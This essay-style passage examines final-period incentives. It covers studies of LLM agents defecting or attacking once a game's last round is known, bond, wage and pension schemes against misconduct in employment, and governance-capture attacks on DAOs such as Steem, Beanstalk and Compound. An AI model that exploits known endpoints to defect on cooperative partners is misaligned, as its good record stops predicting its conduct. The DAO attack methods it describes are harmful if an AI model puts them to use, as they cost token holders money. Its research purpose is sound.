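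In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a Mixtral model defected in the last of three rounds, although its partner had cooperated in the first two. Its stated reasons were that no future rounds remained and that defection gave a higher payoff whatever the partner did. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation among three agents collapsed in the final rounds of a ten-round game.

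The round number may affect a player's move even when the state of the game gives no reason to change it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied a ten-round game in which players pay into a common pool that has to reach a target of 120. Qwen3-235B tended to skip its last payment, and this appeared to depend on the round number rather than on how full the pool was.

Cooperation can last when players do not know which round is last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma without knowing its length, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. The first version of the paper compared this result with the backward-induction prediction, but a correction withdrew the comparison because players who do not know the last round have no reason to follow the induction.

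Language models do not always respond to uncertainty about the last round as theory predicts. In one tournament in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's model cooperated every time, even though each round had a 75% chance of being the last. With the payoffs of the ten-round example, defecting would have gained 3, while the expected future would have been worth only 0.67. In the quantity-setting games of *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that were not told the number of rounds wavered between short-term and long-term play, and the results depended heavily on the model.

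Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, directly tested the effect of announcing the end of a game. Two copies of a model chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. The best outcome for an agent was to attack alone, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and the worst was to do nothing while the other attacked. The first attack ended the game, so the victim could never retaliate, which makes an attack resemble a disabling defection. Every game could last at most ten periods, but only some agents knew this.

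Games ended in an attack in 52 of 80 cases (65%) when the agents did not know the game's length, and in all 80 when they did. In the known-length games, 60 attacks came in period 1 and only one in period 10, so most agents did not wait for the end. Gemini worked back from period 10 to period 1 in its written reasoning and concluded that it should attack at once.

However, one model, Anthropic's Sonnet, accounted for 20 of the 28 additional attacks. It attacked in none of its 20 games with an unknown end and in all 20 with a known end. The other three models already attacked in 52 of their 60 games when the end was unknown.

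The largest study found much more waiting. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma and told them the number of rounds. For the ten-round games, he describes three patterns:

- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round.
- Gemini 3 Pro started at 86.9%, stayed above 54% through round 9 and fell to 0% in round 10.
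- Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100% and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10. By Affonso's account, people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, though he allows that it may not apply backward induction to these choices. Its decline to 56.9% is also hard to interpret. It and the other frontier models played against fixed strategies, some of which always defected, with only one trial for each combination of game and opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after an opponent defected. Some of the decline may therefore be retaliation that would have happened even without a known last round.

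Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop in cooperation between rounds 9 and 10 is much harder to explain as retaliation. In its reasoning, the model also went from frequently mentioning trust and reputation to discussing strategy and defection. Its mostly cooperative behavior in the first nine rounds did not indicate what it would do in the tenth.

A new version of a model can also behave very differently from the last. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. An enforcer that returns a bond early because of an agent's good record is therefore relying on evidence from rounds when defecting could still hurt the agent later, and that evidence may come from a different model. The players in Affonso's games had posted no bond, so his results don't show whether a bond that could still be collected after round 10 would have changed Gemini's last move.

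## Bonds, wage premiums and pensions in employment

Most long careers end at a known retirement date. An employee who will retire in December has little future salary to lose by cheating in November, so an employer that wants honest work to the end needs something else to take away. Economists have debated since the 1970s whether this should be a bond, a high wage or a pension.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, combined bonds, wage premiums and pensions. They focused on people who enforce rules, such as police officers and auditors, because a corrupt officer weakens the penalty for everybody else. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell (2001), offenders pay the officer a bribe of half the fine, so a $10,000 fine would have to rise to $20,000 to deter as much as before.

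### The Becker and Stigler scheme

The official pays a lump sum on taking the job. The employer then pays a little more each year than the official could earn elsewhere, and a large pension at the end. If the employer catches the official in misconduct, it dismisses them, and they lose the remaining premiums and the pension.

Backward induction gives the size of each payment. Let g be the gain from a year's misconduct, p the chance of being caught and r the interest rate. Suppose a dismissed official loses the current year's premium but keeps the gain.

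In the final year, an employee can lose only that year's premium. Misconduct gains the employee g and costs p times the premium on average, so the premium must be at least g/p to deter it. With g = 10,000 and p = 0.2, this minimum is 50,000, the same threshold that the ordinary condition p × B > G sets for a bond.

In the year before, the official also stands to lose the final 50,000, which is worth 47,619 a year in advance at 5% interest. The total at stake again has to be 50,000, so that year's premium only has to supply the missing 2,381. The same calculation applies to every earlier year, and the general formula for the premium is

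(g/p) × r/(1 + r).

On the official's first day, the premiums and the pension are together worth 50,000, however long the career will be. The employer can therefore charge 50,000 for the job without making the official worse off than in other work. The official in effect deposits 50,000 and immediately receives 2,381 as advance interest. The remaining 47,619 grows back to 50,000 by the following year. Lang (1987), in *Why Was There Mandatory Retirement?*, likewise describes the premium as interest on a bond whose principal the worker gets back at retirement.

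The exact figures depend on what a dismissed official loses. Lang assumes that the employer has already paid for the year in which the misconduct occurs, so only later pay is at risk. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, gives a one-year version of Becker and Stigler's model in which an official who is caught also loses the bribe. The official then has only an 80% chance of keeping the gain, and the required premium is g(1 − p)/p. The table extends his version to earlier years using the reasoning above.

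| What a dismissed official loses | Final payment | Premium in each earlier year |
|---|---|---|
| This year's premium and later pay | 50,000 | 2,381 |
| Later pay only (Lang) | 52,500 | 2,500 |
| The bribe, this year's premium and later pay (Olken) | 40,000 | 1,905 |

In all three versions, the final payment is 21 times the annual premium. Most of the deterrent is money the official has not yet received and can lose until the last day.

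### Rising wages and efficiency wages

Lazear argued in 1979 and 1981 that employers take a less visible kind of bond from workers by paying them less than they produce early in their careers and more than they produce later. A worker who loses the job for shirking loses the high pay that was still to come.

This arrangement would also explain mandatory retirement. Senior workers who earn more than they produce may want to stay after their work is no longer worth its cost, so the contract must set a retirement date as well as a wage. Lazear considered such contracts efficient, which implied that the American law against mandatory retirement did harm.

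Lang replied that they are efficient only if deferring pay costs nothing. If workers discount future money at 8% a year and employers at 5%, each extra year of employment means another year of maintaining an expensive bond, so employers save money by ending careers early. With the same g and p as before, Lang's formula implies that the employer retires people while a year of their work is still worth about 1,429 more than the value of the effort and time they give up.

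An efficiency wage pays a worker more than their outside option, and a dismissed worker loses the difference. In the model of Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), the worker deposits nothing. Employers pay more than the wage at which everybody could find a job, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly to the worker.

Akerlof and Katz point out in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* (1986) that Shapiro and Stiglitz assume workers live forever and earn a constant wage. Under that assumption, there is no last year of work. A premium of 2,381 a year forever is worth 50,000 at 5% interest, which is enough to keep the official honest. Over a 30-year career, the same premium is worth only about 38,400 on the first day and 2,381 at the start of the last year, so it is too small throughout. To still work in the last year, a level premium would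 have to be 50,000 every year.

### Why employers rarely ask for bonds

A job that pays an efficiency wage is worth more than the alternatives, so applicants should be willing to pay for it. Carmichael objected in 1985 that employers could recover the premium by charging applicants an entry fee. If a job is worth 50,000 more than its alternatives, a fee of 50,000 leaves nobody queuing for it, and the efficiency wage no longer explains unemployment.

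However, employers hardly ever charge such fees. Akerlof and Katz observe that when the airline TWA asked trainee flight attendants to pay $250 to $1,000 toward a training course in 1986, the request was unusual enough to make the newspapers.

Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) pointed out in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* that employers' spending on supervision is hard to explain. In the simplest model, an employer that catches 2% of cheats instead of 20% can deter cheating equally well by raising the bond from 50,000 to 500,000, and the larger bond costs nothing because honest workers get it back. An employer that could demand any bond would therefore not pay for extra supervision.

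Employers spend a great deal on monitoring workers. In 1983, about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and a later survey put business spending on security at about $12 billion a year. Supervisors also organize work, so only part of their cost goes toward catching cheating. Employee theft still cost businesses an estimated $15 billion to $56 billion a year. Large enough bonds would deter cheating with little monitoring, so something must limit their size.

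The most obvious limit on bonds is that workers lack the money to post them. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this fully explains why bonds are rare, because employers could still take whatever cash new workers have, or pay them nothing at first. Arvan and Esfahani (1993), in *Why Explicit Performance Bonds Are Absent from Employment Contracts*, add that a shortage of cash should make employers favor richer applicants and raise pay steeply over a career, and they cite studies that contradict these predictions. The evidence on pay was disputed, however, as Lang cites earlier findings that wages do rise faster than productivity.

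Akerlof and Katz show that deferred wages do not fully replace an entry fee. They treat the wages an employer holds back as a trust fund that the worker loses on dismissal. The fund is empty on the first day. Suppose a worker can gain 10,000 by cheating and has a 20% chance of being caught. The fund must hold 50,000 for the expected loss to equal the gain. If the employer holds back 5,000 a year, that takes ten years, ignoring interest. After two years the fund holds 10,000, so the expected loss is only 2,000.

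A trust fund deters cheating least at the start of a career, while the threat of losing future work deters it least at the end. In the early years, an employer can either tolerate some cheating or pay more than the market wage. Akerlof and Katz find that paying the higher wage is cheaper in a range of cases, though not always if workers become more productive by staying in the job.

Closer supervision of new workers also helps. Deterring a gain of 10,000 requires certain detection when the fund holds 10,000, but only a 40% chance of detection when it holds 25,000 and a 20% chance when it holds 50,000. In Akerlof and Katz's model, when employers can choose how closely to supervise, their best policy is to supervise new workers intensively and ease off as the fund grows, while still paying some wage premium.

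A proposal for banks has the same gap. In *Performance Bonds for Bankers*, published on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, Mehran and Tracy (2016) recommended bonds to discourage misconduct where monitoring is expensive. When a reader raised the case of recent recruits, the reply was that they would not yet have accumulated a large bond and would need other incentives.

The law also discourages bonds. British and American courts refuse to enforce contract terms they regard as penalties, including payments that exceed the loss caused by the breach. If detection is rare, a bond has to be much larger than the damage from any one breach, so a court would probably refuse to let the employer keep it. But courts generally accept that an employer may fire a worker who shirks, even if the worker loses seniority pay worth more than the damage. This makes the loss of future pay easier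 to enforce than the loss of a posted bond.

Dickens and colleagues doubt that the law is the whole explanation, because few employment disputes have tested the limits of the penalty rule. They suspect that morale matters most. Managers are reluctant to impose a punishment that looks excessive, and honest workers may take a demand for a bond as a sign of distrust. In surveys, most people consider it unfair to auction a job to qualified candidates, which partly supports this view. But Dickens and colleagues rank morale above the other explanations by judgment, and they do not measure how much a bond would reduce workers' effort.

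They also compare employment with renting. Firms that rent out bicycles, cars or video cassettes take a deposit as a bond (B), partly because they would find it hard to refuse a careless customer in the future. Landlords can threaten to end a tenancy, and they often charge less than the market rent so that tenants would lose continuation value (V) if they had to leave.

### The employer's temptation to keep the bond

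An employer that holds 50,000 of a worker's money can gain that amount by falsely accusing the worker. This is more attractive in the worker's final year, when the employer has already had nearly all the work it wanted. Olken gives this as a reason why a government should not simply raise the entry fee and stop auditing, because a high fee encourages it to dismiss officials without cause.

An employer can abuse a bond even when the forfeited money goes to a third party. Baseball teams fine their players and pass the money to charity, so the team gains nothing directly. But as Dickens and colleagues point out, an employer with the power to send a worker's bond to the Red Cross can threaten to do so unless the worker accepts longer hours or lower pay.

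A good reputation may restrain the employer. Akerlof and Katz assume employers are honest because most business is repeat business. They cite a study of company pensions between 1973 and 1979, in which about 75% of pensioners received at least one increase after retiring and many firms paid more than they legally owed. Dickens and colleagues add that large, established firms pay more than small ones at every level of experience, whereas they should be able to pay less if workers' distrust were the main obstacle to bonds.

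Arvan and Esfahani argue that a firm's reputation can protect only a limited number of bonds. Suppose the reputation is worth 2 million in future profits and each worker posts a bond of 50,000. With 20 workers, the firm could seize 1 million, so it does better to stay honest, but with 60 it could seize 3 million and does better to take the money. In their model, each additional worker adds less to output, so the value of staying honest is limited, while the sum the firm could seize keeps growing as it hires.

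A firm that holds its workers' bonds could create jobs just to collect more of them. A contract limiting the number of workers would prevent this if a court could enforce it quickly, but the firm may have spent the money before the court has verified how many workers it has. The danger resembles that of a shared vault, where each person's collateral increases the amount that whoever takes control can steal. Here the firm has that control because it enforces the bonds.

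Workers who expect the employer to cheat will discount its promises, as Lang notes, so deferred pay deters them less. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that the employer will find an excuse not to pay, a pension of 50,000 deters them only as much as a guaranteed 40,000 would. To restore the full deterrent, the employer must promise 62,500, which also increases what it gains by breaking the promise.

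American law limits this temptation by requiring pensions to vest after a certain number of years. An employee keeps a vested pension even if the employer dismisses them. Vesting protects an honest worker from dismissal just before retirement, but it also stops the pension from serving as a bond. Dickens and colleagues count vesting among the legal obstacles to bonding, since an unvested pension would be the most natural way to defer pay.

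According to FindLaw, older English corruption law allowed a public servant to lose pension rights on a second offence. An official who takes a first bribe shortly before retiring is unlikely to face a second conviction, so the rule offered little protection against misconduct at the end of a career.

Lang suggests that a government guarantee of pensions could help when workers fear that their employer will go bankrupt. A guaranteed pension is worth more to the worker, so the threat of losing it deters ordinary cheating more strongly. But the guarantee may weaken deterrence against a disabling defection. If an employee ruins the employer, an unguaranteed pension disappears with the firm whether or not the employee is punished, so it deters as fully as continuation value does. A guaranteed pension may survive the firm, so the employee could ruin the employer and still collect, just as a successful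 defector keeps its bond.

### Evidence from public employees

Field studies have tested the main parts of Becker and Stigler's scheme separately. In an experiment on Indonesian village road projects, Olken (2007) raised the chance of detection by increasing the probability of a government audit from 4% to 100% in some villages and announcing this before construction began. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads and compared what the villages had built with what they claimed to have spent. About 28% of spending on the main road items was missing in villages without the guaranteed audit and 19% in those with it.

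Even a guaranteed audit did not make punishment certain. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of the problems were procedural, such as missing receipts, and did not prove theft. The p in the formula is the chance of losing the job and the pension, which can stay low even when an auditor inspects every project. Audited projects also became more likely to employ relatives of local officials, which the auditors did not check for.

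Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) studied procurement officers' wages during a crackdown on corruption in Buenos Aires hospitals, comparing the prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies. Prices fell by 14.6% in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, and were still 9.7% below their original level over the next seven months. Officers' pay made no clear difference to prices over the whole period, but in the later phase prices had fallen about 2.5% further where officers earned 10% more relative to what they could earn elsewhere.

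This fits the theory, since a high wage deters nobody if there is no chance of losing it, and a large premium is unnecessary when detection is nearly certain. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. During the most intense monitoring, the same difference in pay was associated with an extra fall of about 1%, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the later effect.

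The prospect of future illegal income can discourage officials from other misconduct. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2008) studied an Indian public works program in which officials stole by adding fictitious workers to the payroll. When stealing from projects that paid by the day became more profitable, officials stole less from projects that paid by output. Keeping their jobs had become more valuable, so they had more to lose by being caught.

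An experiment with Indian teachers comes closer to testing a final period. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2007), whose work Olken describes in *Corruption Lecture 2*, gave teachers cameras with tamper-proof date stamps to record their attendance. Teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' attendance and 50 rupees for each further day. A teacher who had attended nine days or fewer before the last day of the month earned nothing extra by coming in that day. Attendance counted toward pay again the next day, when a new month began. The cameras operated on both days, so monitoring alone could not explain a change in attendance between them. Teachers responded to the financial incentive. However, they could expect to return the next day, so the end of the month was a much weaker final period than retirement.

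The gains from such policies often fade. Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, conclude that officials respond to incentives but also find other ways to pursue the same income. In another Indian experiment (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster 2008), an NGO installed time clocks to monitor nurses, and the government agreed to fine those who stayed away. Attendance rose by as much as 24 percentage points in the first six months. Nurses then began reporting many more excused absences, which the district health administration allowed. Sixteen months after the experiment began, their attendance was essentially the same as that of nurses without the clocks.

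## Attackers who capture the vote or the oracle that should punish them

The Indian nurses avoided fines because the officials in charge accepted their excuses. An agent whose judges are accountable to voters may be able to get the same leniency by acquiring votes.

On blockchains, the body that decides whether to impose a penalty is often a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). Smart contracts hold its rules and funds, and the holders of its governance tokens vote on changes. Anyone can gain influence over its decisions by buying tokens. A majority can usually pass any proposal, whether it adjusts a fee, empties the treasury or cancels a penalty.

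### When capture pays

Capturing a vote pays if the decision is worth more to the attacker than control of the vote costs. The cost of control is the price of the votes, less what they fetch afterwards, plus any fees. The condition is

D > N(P − R) + F,

where D is the value of the decision, N is the number of votes needed, P is the price of a vote, R is its resale price and F is the fees.

Suppose a DAO's treasury holds $5 million, its token trades at $10, and an attacker needs 1 million votes to take the treasury. The attack can be profitable even though the votes cost $10 million, twice what the treasury holds. If the attacker can resell the tokens at $6, they lose $4 million on them and come out $1 million ahead. Borrowing the votes is far cheaper, because the lender bears the fall in price.

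| How the attacker obtains 1 million votes | Money tied up | Cost of control |
|---|---|---|
| Buys them and resells at $6 | $10 million | $4 million |
| Buys them and resells at $10, before the price falls | $10 million | Trading fees |
| Borrows them for ten days at 10% a year | Collateral for the loan | About $27,000 |
| Borrows them within a single transaction | None | Loan fee |
| Pays 10,000 small holders $1 each | $10,000 | $10,000 |

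A flash loan lets someone borrow within a single transaction. If the borrower has not repaid by the end, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender needs no collateral.

Bribes can be very small because a small holder has little influence on the result. Suppose each of the 10,000 holders owns 100 tokens and would lose $400 if the attack succeeded and the price fell to $6. If each sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that their own vote will be decisive, selling it costs them 40 cents on average, and a bribe of $1 is enough. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) credit this argument to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. They add that delegates, who vote with other people's tokens, may be even cheaper to bribe because a fall in the price does not hurt them. But most delegates are publicly known and would risk their reputations.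 When Feichtinger and colleagues examined a market where holders rent out their votes, too few were on offer for an attack with rented votes alone.

*Blockchain Governance* (2024) estimates that buying enough tokens to change the result would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars for most proposals in four large DAOs. An attacker could later recover much of that money by reselling the tokens. The estimate also does not apply to holders who already have the votes. In the same DAOs, the three or four largest holders could decide almost every vote, and a harmful decision would cost them only the fall in the value of their own tokens.

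The cost of control also limits what a bond can do when token holders decide on its forfeiture. An agent that has cheated and accepts the verdict loses its bond B. If it tries to capture the vote at a cost of C, with a chance q of success, it loses C for certain and the bond only if the attempt fails. Its expected loss is

(1 − q)B + C.

If an agent posts a bond of 100 and can spend 20 on an attempt to capture the judge that has a 90% chance of success, its expected loss from defecting is 30. The bond therefore deters no better than a bond of 30 would before an incorruptible judge. Doubling the bond to 200 raises the expected loss only to 40. If capture is certain to succeed, the agent never loses more than the cost of capture, however large the bond.

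### The takeover of Steem

Steem is a blockchain built for social media. Its token holders elect 20 of its 21 block producers, who maintain the ledger and can change its rules if 17 of them agree. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* by Li, Palanisamy and colleagues calls the 2020 events on Steem the first de facto takeover of a blockchain.

Steemit, the company that launched Steem, had issued itself a large stake at the start and promised never to use it in producer elections. Li and colleagues put the stake at about 20% of all coins, while Feichtinger and colleagues put it at 30%. On 14 February 2020, Steemit's chairman announced that he had sold the company to Justin Sun, the founder of TRON, a rival blockchain. Sun made no such promise. Ten days later, the producers changed the software so that the stake could not be used to vote.

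The freeze made the stake work much like a bond backing Steemit's old promise, but the producers imposed it before Sun had broken any promise. The producers who later replaced them object in the *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* that the freeze came without notice and rested on speculation. The statement values the frozen 65 million STEEM at about $13 million.

On 2 March, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, three exchanges that hold tokens for their customers, committed more than 42 million STEEM to the election, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*. Within an hour, accounts controlled by Sun had replaced all the elected producers. The new producers immediately revoked the freeze.

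If Sun's 65 million coins were 20% of the supply, the exchanges' 42 million were only about 13%. The exchanges could still fill every seat because a Steem account can give its full weight to each of up to 30 candidates, so the largest united bloc wins all 20 seats. On TRON, voters have to divide their weight among candidates, so a smaller bloc can concentrate its votes and keep some seats. Jeong (2020), in *Centralized Decentralization*, found that allowing fewer votes per account raises the stake needed for a takeover, but only up to a point.

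Buying 42 million coins would have cost about $8.4 million at 20 cents each, the price implied by the $13 million valuation, and more if the purchases had raised the price. Sun did not have to buy them, because the exchanges voted with coins that belonged to their customers. Buterin called this a "de facto bribe attack", in which the exchanges offer depositors convenience and take their votes. Binance's chief executive said that he had approved what he thought was a routine upgrade and that his company "didn't take a penny".

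The customers were also harmed. Under Steem's rules, nobody could withdraw coins committed to voting for 13 weeks, which should deter attackers and lenders. But the Steemit team announced an emergency change that would cut the wait to between one and three days. The lock is a limited deterrent because whoever controls the rules can shorten it.

*Proof-of-Stake In Practice* (2020), a blog commentary, argues that the takeover brought TRON no immediate monetary reward, but that lasting control was worth far more than the cost of staking the coins. It gives no figure for the value of that control. If the argument is right, comparing the cost of votes with the cash an attacker can take immediately will miss some attacks.

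The exchanges soon began to withdraw their votes, and ordinary holders organized. CoinDesk's *Steem Community Mobilizes Popular Vote in Battle With Justin Sun* (2020) reported that by the next day four former producers had regained their seats, which they said was enough to block another contested rule change. Two of them each had support from more than 10,000 accounts, while the leading producer on Sun's side had support from 51. However, Steem weights votes by coin holdings, and Sun eventually won control.

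The dissenters then launched a copy of the blockchain called Hive, on 20 March according to the timetable in The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun's Steemit* (2020). Holders of STEEM received matching coins on Hive, but its founders withheld about 83.2 million coins that would have gone to Sun and some of the producers. Sun kept his coins on Steem. His opponents could make him forfeit coins only on a ledger where he had no votes, and how much he lost depended on how many people moved to Hive. Some later designs include provisions for such a split.

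In May, the new producers on Steem used their control, which had first served to cancel a sanction, to punish the old guard who had imposed it. CoinDesk's *Steem Hard Fork Confiscates $6.3M, Community Immediately Takes It Back* (2020) describes a rule change that seized 23.6 million STEEM from 64 accounts, whose owners the producers accused of attacking the blockchain. Sun denied any involvement. Somebody soon moved the coins to an exchange, apparently to return them to their owners. In a statement, the producers defended the seizure by saying that they had announced it and that it responded to something that had actually happened.

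A similar freeze held on another blockchain, EOSIO. In December 2021, Block.one, the company that launched it, announced it would transfer its founding stake to another company. The elected producers stopped Block.one from controlling the coins, and no takeover followed. Li and colleagues attribute this to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers. The approval threshold cannot explain it, since only 15 of EOSIO's 21 producers need to approve a rule change. Block.one's stake was also much smaller, at about 6% of the supply.

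### Mango Markets and the vote on an amnesty

Steem's judges lost their positions, whereas the attack on Mango Markets, which made loans against tokens pledged as collateral, targeted an oracle. In October 2022, a trader manipulated the price that the oracle reported for MNGO, Mango's own governance token. Feichtinger and colleagues write that this let him take out loans so large that they effectively drained the treasury.

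Collateral for a loan is a bond that the borrower forfeits on default. Suppose an oracle values some tokens at 100 when they would sell for only 10. A borrower who pledges them, borrows 80 and never repays gains 70 even after losing the collateral. The lender can still seize the collateral, but the false price let the borrower post too small a bond. An agent that controls such an oracle can therefore profit from defaulting without capturing the judge.

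The trader then also tried to sway the DAO, whose members could decide whether to pursue him. He offered to return most of the money if they used their treasury to cover the bad debt and gave up any legal action against him. The members rejected this proposal but later passed another, under which he returned part of the funds. He could seek an amnesty without holding a majority of the votes because he had money the members badly wanted.

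An amnesty from the members would have covered only their own claims. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the trader with manipulating the governance token to steal $116 million. He had publicly called the episode a "highly profitable trading strategy". The SEC did not answer to Mango's voters, and the price of their votes did not affect its decision.

### Theft through a vote

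Most captures of DAOs have been plain thefts. The attacker faced no penalty beforehand and wanted only the money that the voters controlled.

Beanstalk, which issued a cryptocurrency meant to hold a stable price, lost about $182 million in this way on 17 April 2022. An attacker took a flash loan of about $1 billion, used it to gain more than the required two-thirds majority, and passed a proposal that handed over the funds. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) puts the attacker's share of the vote at 80%. The attacker made a profit of about $76 million. The loan required no collateral, and even a 1% fee would have been only $10 million.

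Beanstalk's emergency procedure allowed a two-thirds majority to act on a proposal only once it was 24 hours old. The attacker filed a proposal, described it as a donation to Ukraine, and borrowed the votes after the 24 hours had passed. The delay applied only to the proposal, so the borrowed votes counted as soon as the attacker held them.

In May 2023, an attacker used honest voters' majority to take over the DAO of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. The attacker bought some governance tokens and submitted a proposal closely resembling one that the members had already accepted. After the members approved it, the attacker replaced the approved code with a malicious version, took control of the DAO and withdrew governance tokens from it. In the cost-of-control formula, deception reduces N, the number of votes the attacker must pay for, because other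 people cast the rest.

Inattention has the same effect. An attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to Synthetify, a DAO that had been inactive for most of a year, and found that nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then took the DAO's assets. Members of another DAO, Build Finance, noticed a takeover attempt in February 2022 and voted it down. They missed a second attempt the next day, which cost $470,000.

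None of these attackers used their control to avoid forfeiting a bond, so the thefts are only indirect evidence about bonds, but they do show how little it can cost to gain control. Where the same voters decide on forfeitures, a majority that can empty the treasury can also let an offender keep its bond.

### Courts made up of token holders

Some DAOs vote outside the blockchain, where voting is free, and then need someone to report the result to the program that holds the money. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called optimistic certification, which works like the optimistic oracle in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design. A court settles any challenge to a reported result, and the losing side forfeits its collateral.

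The judges in such a court are token holders of a different project. The idea is that few people hold tokens in both projects, so the judges have no reason to favor either side. Kleros runs one such system. UMA, which builds oracles, developed another called oSnap, which Cow Protocol and SuperRare use. Pahari and colleagues object that the DAO gives up some of its independence because outsiders settle its disputes.

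If attackers captured such a court, a liar would keep their collateral and the honest challenger would forfeit theirs. The bond would then deter anyone who expected this outcome from challenging, so false reports would stand without a vote.

A court with many clients also gives an attacker more to win. Suppose control of the court costs $4 million after resale, and the court is hearing ten disputes worth $1 million each. An attacker who captures it would lose $3 million by winning only one dispute but gain $6 million by winning all ten. A court that looks safe in each case may therefore be unsafe overall, unless the price of its votes rises with the total value of the disputes it hears.

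In December 2023, an attacker submitted a false list of decisions that would have moved 46 ether out of the Kleros DAO. Members noticed and submitted a rival list, and the Kleros court chose theirs. With so little at stake, the attacker had no reason to spend heavily on votes, so the episode is weak evidence of how the court would fare in a large dispute.

### How many organizations could attackers take over?

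Pahari and colleagues examined the rules of 48 DAOs with large treasuries, chosen in May 2024, and found seven open to the kind of attack that succeeded in July 2024 at Compound, a lending platform. A group with 29 accounts acquired about 564,000 tokens through exchanges over four months and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound. Its first two proposals failed, and opposition weakened each time. On the third, more than four-fifths of the votes in favor arrived in the last 34 minutes. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, a margin smaller than the number of borrowed tokens.

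The seven DAOs share three weaknesses that Compound had at the time: new buyers can vote at once, nothing guards against a rush of votes at the end, and nobody can stop a malicious proposal that has passed. Fifteen of the 48 DAOs in the sample had nobody who could stop such a proposal. The sample excludes DAOs that had held no vote for six months, like Synthetify before the theft. Feichtinger and colleagues found that smaller DAOs tend to be more at risk, so seven in 48 probably understates the share among all DAOs.

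Weak rules alone do not make an attack profitable, however. Feichtinger and colleagues compared treasuries with the value of the votes in 26 DAOs in early 2024. Most of these DAOs count only tokens that holders have delegated (assigned to a voter) before the vote begins. The owners of just over half of those tokens could divide the treasury among themselves. Even if their tokens then became worthless, they would profit as long as the treasury, excluding the DAO's own tokens, was worth more than half as much as all the delegated tokens.

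This data covers four of the seven DAOs that Pahari and colleagues consider vulnerable. Ampleforth's treasury was worth five times as much as its delegated tokens. Gitcoin's was worth 41% as much and Radicle's 26%, while Uniswap's held only its own token. By this comparison, only Ampleforth was clearly worth robbing if the token's price fell to zero, but a smaller fall would make the others more attractive. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no case in which a majority had divided a treasury this way.

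Low turnout makes capture cheaper. In recent votes in the 26 DAOs, members voted with only 5% of all tokens on average. In six of the DAOs, at least one account held more tokens than everyone had delegated, so its owner could have outvoted all the active members combined by delegating to itself. Limited supply offers some protection, since the main decentralized exchange didn't have enough of any DAO's tokens for sale to match that DAO's delegated votes. But that comparison omits centralized exchanges, where Compound's attackers got most of their tokens.

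Voting on a blockchain also costs money. Dotan, Yaish and colleagues (2023), in *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi*, found that fewer people voted when transaction fees were high in each of three large DAOs. An attacker can therefore wait for a day when fees are high. In Aave, another lending platform, they also found accounts that held governance tokens just long enough to pass a single proposal. Members later judged several of these proposals harmful and reversed them.

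### Defenses that worked and failed

A flash loan must be repaid within one transaction, so any delay between acquiring a token and voting with it stops attackers from voting with flash-loaned tokens. Many DAOs therefore count the tokens that people held at a fixed moment before voting starts. Some set that moment only one block after the proposal appears, which leaves honest holders almost no time to delegate their tokens. A fixed moment also doesn't stop patient buyers. Compound's attackers spent months collecting tokens, so a holding period of a few days would have excluded only their latest purchases.

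Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives the most weight to voters who lock up their tokens for as long as four years. Wango and colleagues report no successful flash-loan attack on it. A long lock keeps an attacker from selling quickly, so the attacker bears the full fall in price that the attack causes. But it does not prevent bribery, and other projects openly pay Curve's locked voters to direct rewards their way.

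A lock also fails to deter attackers who can earn enough from their votes while the lock lasts. Balancer, another exchange, introduced locked voting, and a trader known as Humpy gained 35% of the votes. According to Dotan and colleagues, Humpy directed $1.8 million in rewards to its own trading pool, which earned Balancer only $17,000. Humpy did not need to resell the votes, because the rewards arrived during the lock. When Balancer's members changed the rules, Humpy moved to a different pool and kept collecting large rewards.

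Vetoes have the best record. Pahari and colleagues count ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to win a vote. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. At Venus in 2021, a proposal to hand over control of the platform promised its supporters $29 million in tokens and won a majority, but the developers canceled it. Ten cases is a small sample, and a veto works only if its holder is watching. Nobody used Yuan Finance's veto against the first attack, which took about $280,000, but it stopped the later attempts. Beanstalk and Compound both gave trusted parties a similar power after their losses.

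Rules against last-minute voting are less common. Lido, which manages staked ether, accepts only "no" votes on the final day, and three other DAOs in the sample extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the minimum turnout late. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have saved Compound.

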